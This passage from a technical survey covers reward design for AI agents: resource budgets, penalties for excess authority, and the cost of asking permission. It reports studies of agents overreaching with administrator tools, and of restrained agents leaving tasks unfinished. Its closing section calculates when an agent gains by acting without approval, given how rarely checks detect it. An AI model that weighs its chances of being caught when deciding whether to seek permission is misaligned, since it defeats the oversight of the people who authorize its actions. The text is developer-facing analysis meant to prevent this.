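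Suppose the agent exceeds the tightest of six budgets in 20% of rollouts and never exceeds the others. The pooled rate is 3.3%, which is below a $\delta$ of 5%, so a single shared multiplier would fall. With separate multipliers, the one for the tightest budget would rise and the others would stay at zero.

Even with this repair, the agent may keep to the limit on easy tasks at a given budget and use up its permitted 5% of overruns on the hardest ones. Separate constraints for different kinds of task would prevent this, but each multiplier would then be adjusted using fewer rollouts.

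### Lag and oscillation

In the worked example, the multiplier $\lambda$ rose again at the third update even though average calls had already fallen from 16 to 11. When the average reached 8, $\lambda$ was nearly twice what it had been at 14. Because $\lambda$ is a running sum of past violations, it tends to rise for too long and then fall for too long.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel addressed this problem in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). Engineers call the running sum integral control, one of three terms in the controllers that hold machines at a set temperature or speed. Stooke and colleagues added the other two, a proportional term that follows the current violation and a derivative term that responds to how fast the cost is rising. The penalty can then start to fall as soon as the violation shrinks.

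The three language-model studies use the plain update. In the 1.5-billion-parameter run by Li and colleagues, the multiplier peaked around step 150 and took about another 300 steps to approach zero. By the end, training responses averaged about 2,000 tokens, half the target. Li and colleagues describe this as stable convergence, and accuracy did not suffer. On tasks where longer work solves more problems, undershooting a limit by half could lower the success rate considerably.

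The step size seems to matter less than one might expect. When Liu and colleagues varied it tenfold, accuracy stayed between 47.6% and 48.3%. However, Li and colleagues used a step size ten times larger for their 8,000-token target than for their other two targets, so developers cannot yet ignore it.

Agents may oscillate more than these mathematics models did, because calls come in whole units and a half-finished task may be useless. In the earlier example of a task that takes exactly five calls and succeeds 90% of the time, the agent should make all five calls at any weight below 0.18 per call and none above it. If the limit is an average of three calls, no single weight makes three the best choice. The multiplier would rise past 0.18, the calls would stop, and the multiplier would fall until they resumed. Training on many different tasks smooths this out, because the agent gives up on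 each at a different weight. The convergence proof in *LACONIC* assumes a smooth response to the multiplier.

### Why a cap removes the guarantee

An unlimited multiplier can make failure more attractive than success. Liu and colleagues therefore cap it at

$$\Lambda = \frac{B}{L_{\max} - B}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the longest response that training allows. With a limit of 1,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is one third. A correct answer of 4,000 tokens then loses the whole reward of 1 and ties with a short wrong answer, but never scores below it.

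As with Rate and Dual, the cap also restricts how hard training can push an agent that still overspends. The proof that the method meets its token limit rules out this problem by assuming that the best policy at the cap already stays within the limit. It also assumes that each policy update finds the best possible policy. Under these assumptions, penalizing only the excess tokens lowers the success rate by at most $B / L_{\max}$. With a limit of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the bound allows a loss of up to 50 percentage points, so the experiments are far more informative.

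Lamb and colleagues claim no guarantee for their capped penalty weights. Their update helps reduce lag by capping both the stored multiplier and the weight applied to the agent. If only the applied weight were capped, at 1, the multiplier could climb until it corresponded to a weight of 3. Once the agent began to comply, the stored value would have to come down from 3 to 1 before the applied weight could fall. With both capped, the applied weight starts to fall at the next update.

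### Weights that follow other signals

A developer who puts accuracy first can swap the objective and the constraint, minimizing cost subject to a success rate of at least, say, 78%. Training then raises the token penalty when the success rate is above the target and lowers it when the rate is below. On the earlier accuracy curve, token use would settle at about 3,370 tokens.

The Adaptive Length Penalty in *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the penalty weight for each prompt according to how often the model solves it. Sun et al. and EAPO use the same signal to weight penalties on search and tool calls. None of these rules includes a target level of resource use, so the developer finds out how much the agent uses only after training.

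*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts weights according to how much each part of the reward still varies, on the rationale that the model can learn little more from a reward that nearly every rollout already earns. In every batch, it divides the standard deviation of each part by its mean and weights the parts in proportion to the result. If half the rollouts succeed, the ratio for success is 1. If 95% use the right format, the ratio for format is about 0.23, so success gets 81% of the weight shared between the two.

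He et al. tested this on tool calling with rewards for format and correctness, not for resource use. Overall accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.0 points across two model sizes and two training algorithms. The rule could fail badly with a resource penalty because it responds to variation in use, not the level of use. If every rollout made forty calls, the penalty would not vary and would get no weight. Developers also still set a priority for each part of the reward by hand, and that priority multiplies the automatic weight.

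### What the developer still chooses

Choosing the limit still requires judgement, and the choice matters more than the related settings. When Liu and colleagues lowered the limit for DeepScaleR-1.5B from 2,000 tokens to 1,000, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.1% and average length on the benchmarks fell from 2,462 tokens to 1,643. Training can meet either limit about equally well, and the method provides no way to choose between them.

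The multiplier can help a developer choose the limit. In the textbook version, its final value measures how fast expected reward would rise as the limit is loosened. If $\lambda$ settles at 0.3, a limit 1% higher would raise expected reward by about 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points of success when success earns 1. The developer can compare that gain with the price of the extra tokens and adjust the limit. This estimate is only approximate if training penalizes just the excess or caps the multiplier, and it is meaningless if the multiplier is still oscillating.

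The developer also decides what counts toward the limit. Lamb and colleagues count every token the agent writes, including its reasoning, but not the tokens it reads. Under that rule, a short command that returns a very long file adds little to the total, even though the developer pays to process the file. Training adjusts the multiplier based on whatever total it receives, so it enforces the limit just as firmly when the total measures the wrong quantity.

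## Charging for authority beyond what the task needs

Whether an agent should be penalized for using an access right depends on the task. Suppose repairing a crashing service requires changing a configuration file. The agent should make that change if the user asked for a repair, but not if the user only asked why the service crashes. A flat penalty for writing to files would discourage the change in both cases. Some developers instead penalize only excess authority, meaning authority the agent used beyond what someone judged sufficient for the task.

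### The sufficient-authority envelope

Tu and Tu use a program they call a broker to rate every action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions of authority. Before the action runs, the broker rates it by parsing the command, its options and the files it names, which captures attempts that the environment blocks. Afterwards it rates the action again by inspecting changed files, running processes and service records, which captures effects that the command's text did not reveal. The broker keeps the higher rating on each dimension.

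The authority of a whole rollout is the highest rating that any action reached on each dimension:

$$\mathbf{z}_\tau = \max_{t} \, \mathbf{z}(a_t)$$

Each task $x$ also has a sufficient-authority envelope, $\mathbf{z}_{\text{req}}(x)$, which sets the level on each dimension that the task's reviewers judged to be enough. The excess is whatever lies above it:

$$\Delta(\tau, x) = \max\left(\mathbf{z}_\tau - \mathbf{z}_{\text{req}}(x),\; 0\right)$$

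This maximum applies to each dimension separately. With invented ratings, the two repairs of the crashing service might compare as follows:

| Dimension | Envelope | Narrow repair | Administrator's route | Excess of the administrator's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing files or other state | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Running code | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Reaching outside the environment | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
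| Reading sensitive data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breadth of effects | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Changes that outlast the job | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The narrow repair has no excess. It stays below the envelope on breadth but earns no credit for that, so an agent cannot use restraint on one dimension to offset excess on another. It also cannot dilute one dangerous command with many harmless ones, because the rollout keeps the highest rating. However, once the agent has run one command at administrator level, further commands at that level do not increase the excess. Tu and Tu therefore add a capped penalty for excess at each step.

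An envelope can solve a problem that a flat penalty weight could not. In the earlier example of four tasks, any flat penalty large enough to stop the agent from requesting an unneeded server, worth 25 points of success, also stopped a needed request worth 15. If the envelope includes the server wherever the task needs it, the agent can request it there without penalty. A penalty of more than 25 points on requests outside the envelope then stops only the unneeded request. The developer no longer has to find one penalty that suits every task, but somebody has to know what each task needs.

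### Trading authority for success

Tu and Tu combine the excess with seven other terms:

$$R = 0.60S + 0.20E + 0.10H - \left(0.20P + 0.75B + 0.12F_r + 0.05F_u + 0.05U\right)$$

$S$ is 1 if the agent completed the task, and $E$ measures whether it gathered enough evidence before answering, for instance by reading the log. $P$, the penalty for excess authority, combines the weighted excess, an extra charge for excess access to secrets, a term for confidence in the labels and the capped charge per step. $U$ penalizes long or looping sequences of actions, and $H$ rewards handing the task to a person when that is the right choice. $B$ measures the severity of actions that the broker blocked. $F_u$ marks malformed or unsupported actions, and $F_r$ marks reads that the task forbade.

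Leaving out $U$, $H$, $F_u$ and $F_r$, some possible rollouts would earn:

| Rollout | S | E | P | B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the service within the envelope | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Repairs it with administrator rights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Reads the log, stays within the envelope, fails | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Uses administrator rights and fails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
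| Gives up at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Repairs it, with one severe blocked attempt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.15 |

The over-privileged repair earns three times as much as the careful failure, and $P$ would have to reach 3 before the two tied. This reward therefore puts a price on excess authority without ruling it out. If both routes gather the same evidence, the broader one brings more reward exactly when

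$$0.60\,\Delta p > 0.20\,P, \quad \text{or} \quad \Delta p > \frac{P}{3}$$

where $\Delta p$ is again the gain in the chance of success. At $P = 1$, the agent should exceed its envelope for 34 extra points of success but not for 33. Suppose a restart has just failed with a network error, and administrator rights would fix the service 99% of the time. If a second restart would work 90% of the time, the agent should try it. If a second restart would work only 60% of the time, the agent should take the administrator rights, even though the network error had nothing to do with its access.

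Blocked attempts carry a much larger penalty. At full severity, the penalty is 0.75 per attempt, which is more than the reward for completing the task. Under this reward scheme, an agent should overreach when the environment allows it and the gain is large, but it should fail the task rather than try something the broker will block.

With this trade, the agent should also learn to finish tasks first and to finish them with less authority later. If a group contains the first four rollouts in the table, Dr. GRPO gives them advantages of +0.40, +0.20, −0.20 and −0.40, so training reinforces the over-privileged repair. Once every rollout succeeds, a group with two repairs within the envelope and two outside it would give each of the first pair +0.10 and each of the second −0.10, so training would favor the narrow repairs.

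### Ranking restraint above success

Yang and colleagues, who measured overreach in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, also trained models against it, with a reward that reverses this order. Their training tasks resemble those in their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, with narrow "standard" tools and broader "risk" tools that can all do the job. The first call to a standard tool returns a temporary error and the second works, while a risk tool works immediately. The reward has four levels:

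| Rollout | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completes the task with standard tools only | 1 |
| Turns to a risk tool after trying every standard tool | 0.3 |
| Fails without escalating, for example by giving up early | 0.1 |
| Uses a risk tool before trying every standard tool | −1 |

A further adjustment for length and efficiency can add up to 0.1 or subtract up to 0.6. This can reverse the order of the two middle levels, but it cannot make premature escalation score higher than restraint.

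The next table shows both rewards for the same four rollouts, each with its group mean subtracted. Yang and colleagues trained with GRPO, which can also divide by the group's standard deviation, but that would not change the sign of any value.

| Rollout | Trading reward | Ranking reward |
|---|---|---|
| Success within bounds | +0.40 | +1.23 |
| Overreaching success | +0.20 | −0.78 |
| Restrained failure | −0.20 | +0.33 |
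| Overreaching failure | −0.40 | −0.78 |

With the trading reward, the agent learns to complete the task, using less authority if it can, whereas with the ranking reward it learns to put staying within bounds ahead of completing the task. No gain in the chance of success can justify early escalation under the ranking reward, because escalating early earns −1, the lowest possible reward, and the agent can always avoid it.

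The ranking lets the agent escalate, which it needs to do if the standard tools are broken. But in this environment a second call always works, so the 0.3 also rewards avoidable escalation. A policy that maximizes reward would call a standard tool again and earn 1, but one that has not learned to retry still has a reason to try the standard tools and then escalate.

A developer's choice between the two orders should depend partly on how far they trust the judgement of what a task needs. Suppose a reviewer overlooked that only an administrator can edit the service's configuration file. Under the trading reward, the agent earns more by fixing the service (0.60) than by leaving it down (0.20). A strict ranking would teach it to leave the service down, though the 0.3 level softens this by letting the agent escalate once the narrow tools have failed. If the judgement is right and the broader tool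 could wipe a customer database, the trading reward looks far too lenient, since a 34-point gain in success would be enough to justify using that tool.

A larger weight can put avoiding excess privilege ahead of task success instead of trading one off against the other. If Tu and Tu had set the weight on $P$ above 0.60, an over-privileged success with $P = 1$ would have earned less than a careful failure. The agent could still have gained from smaller excesses. At a weight of 0.60, an excess of $P = 0.2$ would increase expected reward whenever it raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points.

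*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) ranks rollouts without fixed levels. A judge compares whole rollouts on the same task and awards up to 3 points. It can score safe tool use above unsafe progress, or an early refusal above a late abort. The reward also subtracts a penalty for long turns, which starts at 400 tokens and reaches 3 at 1,600. A single turn of 1,600 tokens could therefore cancel all the points the judge gave for safety.

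### What training with envelopes achieved

Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks, with eight rollouts per task. The agent used a terminal and services reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and tools. They tested it on another 500 tasks, of which 300 were variants of the training tasks and 200 came from task families excluded from training. The main measure was safe success, which requires the agent to complete the task with enough evidence, leave everything in the required state and cause no excess-authority event.

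| Result over 2,896 attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 68.9% | 99.27% |
| Safe success | 64.36% | 98.48% |
| Completed it with excess authority | 4.56% | 0.79% |

Most of this improvement came from completing tasks that the original model had failed, not from greater restraint. Safe success rose by 34.1 points, while excess-authority events fell by only 3.8 points. A better measure of restraint is the share of completed attempts that involved excess authority, which fell from 6.6% to 0.8%. Some of the original model's failures may also have been failures of restraint, since it went for planted lures 79 times and attempted forbidden reads 52 times. The trained model did neither.

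Completion stopped improving before restraint did. On a subset of 206 test tasks, the completion rate was 98.4% after 500 training steps and no higher after 1,500. Over the same period, excess-authority events fell from about 25 to 12 in 1,648 attempts. The trading reward should produce this order, although the counts are small.

The headline figures come from the best of three training runs. Safe success on the 206-task subset was 85.98%, 97.63% and 86.29% in the three runs, compared with 61.65% before training. Tu and Tu chose the second run based on these scores, then tested it on all 500 tasks, which include those 206. The three-run average of about 90% better indicates what another developer should expect. Tu and Tu report that two runs were unstable and produced malformed arguments for some unfamiliar services.

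It is also unclear how much the penalty on excess authority contributed, because Tu and Tu leave the experiments that would isolate its effect to future work. Their task checks already rejected unrequested writes, so a model trained on the same tasks with no weight on $P$ might also have learned some restraint.

The trained model depended little on being told to be careful. Safe success stayed at 97.63% when Tu and Tu removed the least-privilege wording from its prompt, and was 97.39% with a one-line prompt. However, excess-authority events doubled under the one-line prompt, from 0.73% to 1.46%.

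The restraint learned in training did not carry over to ToolPrivBench, where the original model overreached in 45.2% of scenarios and the trained one in 45.0% under the default prompt. Telling the models to use the least privilege lowered these rates to 41.2% and 37.9%, so training seems to have made the model somewhat more responsive to that instruction. One likely reason for the poor transfer is that overreach on ToolPrivBench mostly follows a failed call, while only 145 of the 1,500 training tasks dealt with recovering from errors or handing over to a person.

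Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks. Half were old tasks, included to prevent forgetting, and half imitated ToolPrivBench, with temporary errors and tempting shortcuts. Overreach on ToolPrivBench fell to 38.05% under the default prompt and to 26.65% with the instruction. The model also completed more of the benchmark's 544 scenarios (533, up from 514), so it did not reduce overreach simply by doing less. Safe success on the original test barely changed.

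The reward formula and its weights were the same in both rounds of training, so the choice of tasks made the difference on ToolPrivBench. A developer who sees no improvement there should look at the training tasks before raising the penalty. The second round is weaker evidence that restraint generalizes, because Tu and Tu wrote half of its tasks with this benchmark in mind.

### What training with the ranking achieved

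Yang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, first to imitate 1,994 demonstrations of careful tool choice and then by reinforcement learning on 1,199 other tasks with the four-level reward. On ToolPrivBench, training reduced the share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B overreached from 64.9% to 27.02%. After training, Qwen3-4B overreached in 39.71% of scenarios and its reasoning variant, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, in 18.93%.

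These results come from training on both the demonstrations and the reward. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the reward alone, its average reward fell to near zero and stayed there. They suggest that without demonstrations the model could not reliably produce valid tool calls. An agent that does nothing earns 0.1, so a reward near zero would also be consistent with a policy that had stopped acting. When demonstrations came first, rewards nearly reached their maximum during training, but the trained models still overreached in 19% to 40% of the test scenarios.

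The training reduced general ability only slightly. The largest drop was 3.3 points, for Qwen3-4B on MetaTool, which tests whether a model correctly identifies when to use a tool and which one to pick. Tu and Tu's model gained 1.7 points on a 1,000-question sample of the same test.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a poor substitute for either reward. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after applying AgentAlign, an existing method for this training. AgentAlign cut the harmful-behavior score from 67.4% to 10.5% for Ministral-8B and from 41.9% to 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. But overreach on ToolPrivBench fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% for Ministral-8B, and it rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. ToolPrivBench tasks are ordinary requests, such as enrolling a student in a course, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests has no reason to refuse them.

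### Showing the agent each tool's privilege

Agents may sometimes overreach because they cannot easily tell which of their tools is the most powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this without training. They added a short note to every tool description in ToolPrivBench, giving the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The agent received no penalty for ignoring the cost.

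Across eight models, the notes lowered overreach by up to 19.3 points, with the largest drop in Qwen3.5-397B (from 38.4% to 19.1%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, which overreached in only 1.5% of scenarios without the notes, showed no measurable change. Notes in the same format that gave each tool's response time did not reduce overreach in any model, so the effect depended on the notes' content and not just on the added text.

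Qwen3-8B allows a rough comparison with training, because both studies tested it.

| Method | Overreach before | Overreach after |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and ranking reward | 64.9% | 27.0% |
| Privilege notes | 56.6% | 40.6% |
| Least-privilege instruction | 56.6% | 29.8% |
| Notes and instruction together | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The starting rates differ because the studies ran the model differently, so small gaps in this table mean little. Still, the notes and the instruction together reduced overreach about as much as training did, and they cost almost nothing. A developer should try them before training a model, and anyone who claims a benefit from training should compare it with the benefit from the notes and the instruction.

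But ToolPrivBench's usual measure exaggerates what the notes achieved. It counts a risk tool only if the agent has not yet tried every standard tool. An agent that calls each standard tool once, gets three temporary errors and then takes administrator rights does not count as overreaching, although a second call to any of the three would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues separated these delayed escalations from the premature ones. Their results for Qwen3.5-397B were:

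| What the agent saw | Premature escalation | Delayed escalation | Completed without a risk tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% |

With the notes alone, a rise in delayed escalation offset most of the drop in premature escalation, and the same happened in three other models. The instruction did more to prevent escalation altogether, probably because it directs the agent to retry at the same privilege level. With both, Qwen3-8B still used a risk tool at some point in 63.4% of scenarios, down from 70.4%.

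The same gap affects the training results, since the ToolPrivBench rates reported by Yang and colleagues and by Tu and Tu count only premature escalation. The ranking reward even gives 0.3 for delayed escalation, so some of the trained models' improvement could come from escalating later rather than not at all. Delay is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the trained Qwen3-4B got errors from two standard tools, called the second one again and finished the task without a risk tool.

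Restrained agents can also leave tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of scenarios with no extra information, because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32.0%, and in nearly all of those cases it used no risk tool. With the notes, Llama-3.1-8B's overreach fell from 12.9% to 3.9%, but this was partly because it completed fewer scenarios. Its completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2%, often because it called tools that did not exist.

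### Who decides what a task needs

The main weakness of penalizing excess authority is that the penalty depends on somebody's judgement of how much authority a task needs. Tu and Tu acknowledge that their dimensions, weights and envelopes encode judgements that may be wrong, and they wrote a justification for each task's risk ratings. AI coding tools produced most of the tasks under human supervision, so some of those judgements may have originated with a model. Tu and Tu also chose the reward weights manually and did not test substantially different values, so their results don't show that 0.20 is a better weight on $P$ than 0.05 or 0.60.

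People disagree about a tool's privilege level even when they judge one tool at a time with a written rubric. An independent rater disagreed with Parkinson and colleagues' classification of 27 out of 150 tools. In 20 of those cases, the rater chose "administer" where they had chosen "write", the distinction that matters most here. Such errors may be tolerable in a note in a tool description. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, in 100 scenarios on two models, the notes kept most of their effect. Nobody has run the same test on a training reward, where the agent would be trained on the wrong labels thousands of times.

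Users seldom state the limits of an agent's authority. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a casual request to tidy a folder that held two junk files, two project files and an old backup of login credentials. Only the junk files should have been deleted, a limit that seems obvious once written down but was not in the request. Three of the four coding agents tested deleted the credentials.

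Developers could replace some of this judgement with tests. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the permissions requested in instruction files for coding agents by removing one at a time and rerunning the task in a sandbox. If the result still passes its functional tests, the task did not need that permission. *PRISM* (2026) similarly treats whether a task needs a tool as a causal question that an experiment can answer. On three benchmarks, agents limited to its restricted sets of tools succeeded nearly as often as agents with full access, with far less potential for damage. The results of such tests depend on the agent, because a weak agent may need a broad tool that a stronger one does not.

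Testing permissions by removing them one at a time can also mislead when two permissions substitute for each other. The task succeeds without either one, so the test marks both as unnecessary, although removing both would make the task impossible. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish and found more than one minimal set of permissions for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its cloud services, and for 3.2% of Google's. The competing sets always authorized different operations. Severity scores often fail to settle the choice, because the scales tend to give the sets the same level. Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints and one that reaches 11.

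A single envelope cannot express "either of these, but not both". Suppose the agent could repair the service by editing a file or by calling an outside management tool, and neither route is clearly narrower. If the envelope covers only the file edit, the agent is penalized for an equally careful repair through the management tool. If it covers both, the agent can use both in one rollout without penalty. A developer could avoid this by writing one envelope for each acceptable route and charging the agent for authority beyond the nearest one, but would then have more judgements to get right.

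## What it should cost to ask permission

When nobody has written down how much authority a task needs, the agent can ask a person. Suppose the agent repairing the crashing service finds it must restart a database that other services share. It can request approval, restart the database without asking, or leave the service down.

Developers penalize permission requests so that the agent stops interrupting people over trivial matters. Unlike penalties on tokens or privilege, which discourage excess, this penalty discourages restraint. If the token penalty is too high, the agent gives up on tasks, and the developer will notice the lower success rate. But if the request penalty is too high, the agent may restart the database without approval, and its success rate may even rise.

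### Why requests have a price

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post about its coding agent, reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. According to the post, the number of prompts causes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, but the acceptance rate alone cannot confirm that.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which puts the acceptance rate for permission prompts at 97%, describes a later and more direct experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual prompts with an automated check,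 and the testers had no projects of their own at risk, so real users may be more careful. Still, the decline over a session fits the idea that each prompt uses up some attention.

Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, compared with 3% of prompts for single actions. People may read a few large requests more carefully than many small ones, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Frequent prompts can lead users to give up control. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost anything.

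The decline in attention suggests a rough way to set the penalty for asking permission. If the decline is steady, each prompt lowers the chance of catching a later dangerous command by about a quarter of a percentage point. Suppose one session in a hundred contains such a command, and the damage would offset the value of 100 completed tasks. The penalty for a routine prompt should then be about 0.0025 of the value of a completed task for lost attention, plus an amount for the time it takes to read. If the damage would offset 1,000 tasks, the attention part of the penalty rises to 0.025.

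### When a question is worth its price

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, trained a simulated household robot to decide when to ask. The robot watches a simulated person over several days and tries to help. Before acting, it can ask what the person intends or what exactly they need. With $c$ as the price of a question, each decision earns:

| | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---|---|
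| Ask | $1 - c$ | $-c$ |
| Act without asking | $-1$ | $1$ |

If the question is needed with probability $p$, asking has an expected reward of $p(1 - c) - (1 - p)c = p - c$. Acting without asking has an expected reward of $(1 - p) - p = 1 - 2p$. Asking therefore pays when

$$p > \frac{1 + c}{3}$$

With a penalty of $c = 0.2$ for asking, the robot should ask if the probability that it needs to is above 0.40. Even with no penalty, the threshold is one third, because a needless question forfeits the reward of 1 for acting correctly alone. The penalty has a modest effect by comparison, since raising it from 0 to 0.2 raises the threshold by less than seven percentage points. He et al. do not report the penalty they used.

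The penalty for a wrong action can matter more than the penalty for asking, $c$. If the robot loses $L$ instead of 1 for acting when it should have asked, the threshold for asking becomes $(1 + c)/(2 + L)$. At $c = 0.2$ and $L = 10$, the robot should ask whenever there is more than a 10% chance that it needs to. A reward that penalizes fetching the wrong cup and wiping a disk equally will produce too many questions about cups or too few about disks.

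He and colleagues also trained a version with one penalty for any question and another for an error made without asking. Its best policy is to ask when the chance of error exceeds the first penalty divided by the second, so a question with no penalty is always worth asking. This version and the one trained by reinforcement learning both helped accurately while asking less often than a model prompted with examples, which asked the most. Both trained versions often asked a lot at first and less as they learned the person's habits. The robot also had a daily limit on questions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the limit.

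The study's efficiency measure also penalizes questions heavily. It divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step, so another question improves the score only if it raises accuracy by more than the current score. At a score of 0.6, a question has to raise the chance of correct help by more than 60 points, whereas the training reward with $c = 0.2$ favors asking once the gain passes 40 points. A developer who uses the efficiency score to choose between agents could pick one that asks too little by the standard of its own training reward.

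### Searching instead of asking

An agent that lacks information can often look for it before it bothers anyone. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, worked out the best policy for this choice in a mathematical model, without training an agent. In their example, there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. A search costs 0.1 and each period of delay costs 1. The person is available in half of all periods, and answering costs them 1. The agent also pays a fee when it submits its question:

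| Submission fee | Failed searches before asking | Chance that the next search would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 0 | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 21% |
| 8 | 3 | 7.9% |
| 60 | 6 | 1.1% |

A high penalty for asking makes the agent keep searching long after the search has become nearly hopeless. With a low penalty, it asks at once, keeps searching while it waits, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

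When an agent has other useful work to do, it can be best to ask sooner, because the person can answer while the agent works. In another example, with even odds that the answer is in the records, adding one unit of other work raised the person's chance of having to answer from 50% to 75%. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against judging agents only by how rarely they ask.

The right penalty for asking permission also depends on which other agents are waiting. Suppose two agents need an answer from the same person, and each period of delay causes a loss of 4 for one agent and 1 for the other. If the person is available half the time and answers the more urgent agent first, the other waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds an expected loss of 2. A fixed penalty in a training reward cannot reflect how many other agents are waiting on a given day.

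### A price or a quota

A developer who cannot say how much a question is worth can limit how many the agent may ask. The agent should then save its questions for when they help most, but if it expects to have some left over, it has no reason to hold back a question of little value.

In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) tested both methods in small planning problems where an agent can ask an adviser of unknown quality. In a rock-collecting problem, each request carried a one-point penalty. Because of this penalty, agents that were unsure about the adviser never asked, even when the adviser was nearly perfect, so they never learned how useful asking was. An agent that assumed the adviser was good asked about 2.7 times per trial and scored 11.8 with the best adviser, compared with 10.2 for an agent that took no advice.

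The researchers also tested a quota of one question per trial on a different problem, in which the agent chases a moving target. Agents improved modestly with a good adviser, but when the adviser became unreliable, they did worse than an agent that never asked. Because the penalty and the quota were tested on different problems, the results don't show which works better. They suggest that an agent needs to be able to ask some questions early on at a low penalty, much as agents in other experiments needed to practice with a tool before being penalized for using it.

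A developer can also combine the two methods. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube. The arm could ask for a corrective action when its progress stalled, with a penalty for each question, a fixed budget and a waiting period between questions. It always succeeded and used 13.2% of its budget, while an arm that always asked used 26.6%. But an arm that asked at random also always succeeded and used 12.6%, so on this easy task the savings came from asking less often rather than from choosing better moments to ask.

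Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a module that passes clarifying questions between cooperating language-model agents. The penalty for asking is proportional to the count of recent questions minus one, so the first question isn't penalized. The reward function also gives the module a bonus whenever no further clarification is needed after a question. As written, the bonus applies even if the question was needless to begin with, so the penalty has to offset a reward for asking.

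A penalty that rises with each permission request makes sense in one respect, because people become less attentive with each prompt. But any penalty per request also favors asking once for administrator rights over asking three times for narrow ones. To avoid this, the developer would have to penalize broader requests more.

Quotas are riskier for permission requests than for requests for information. When the household robot runs out of questions, it acts on its best guess. An agent that runs out of permission requests should stop instead, which requires a mechanism separate from the quota.

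### Why permission is different

The experiments so far concern clarification, in which the agent asks for information or advice, such as which database the user meant. A permission request asks for authorization to act. An agent can be certain that restarting the database would fix the service and still need approval to restart it.

Acting without authorization can be wrong even when it causes no other harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of overreach, gives the example of an agent that adds a reaction to its own pull request (a proposed code change) without being asked.

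A reward designed for clarification can therefore train an agent not to ask permission when it should. Suppose a developer reuses the household robot's reward and counts a permission request as needed only if the user would have refused. Users refuse about 3% of prompts, far below the 40% threshold at $c = 0.2$, so the best policy is never to ask. Asking would become the better choice only if the penalty for a missed refusal were more than 38 times the reward for acting correctly. The developer could instead count a request as needed whenever the rules require approval, whatever the user would have answered.

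Experience should reduce an agent's requests for clarification more than its requests for permission. A robot that has learned a person's habits needs less clarification, but an agent that has learned that a user usually approves restarts still needs approval for the next one, unless the user has given standing permission.

### When asking beats going ahead

Whether an agent asks for permission also depends on what happens if it doesn't. Suppose completing the task earns $V$ with or without approval. The developer's checks detect an unapproved action with probability $q$ and subtract a penalty $F$. If the person always agrees, asking earns $V - c$ and going ahead earns $V - qF$ on average. Asking pays only if

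$$c < qF$$

Suppose the penalty for asking is $c = 0.05$ and the penalty for being caught acting without approval is $F = 0.75$. If checks catch 10% of unapproved actions, the expected penalty for not asking is 0.075, so the agent should ask. If they catch only 5%, the expected penalty is 0.0375, and the agent should go ahead without asking. The break-even detection rate is 6.7%, which falls to 1.3% if the developer lowers $c$ to 0.01. If detection also undoes the work, so that the agent loses $V$ as well, the agent should ask when $c < q(F + V)$, where $q$ is the detection rate. With $V = 1$ and $c = 0.05$, the agent should then ask even at a 5% detection rate.

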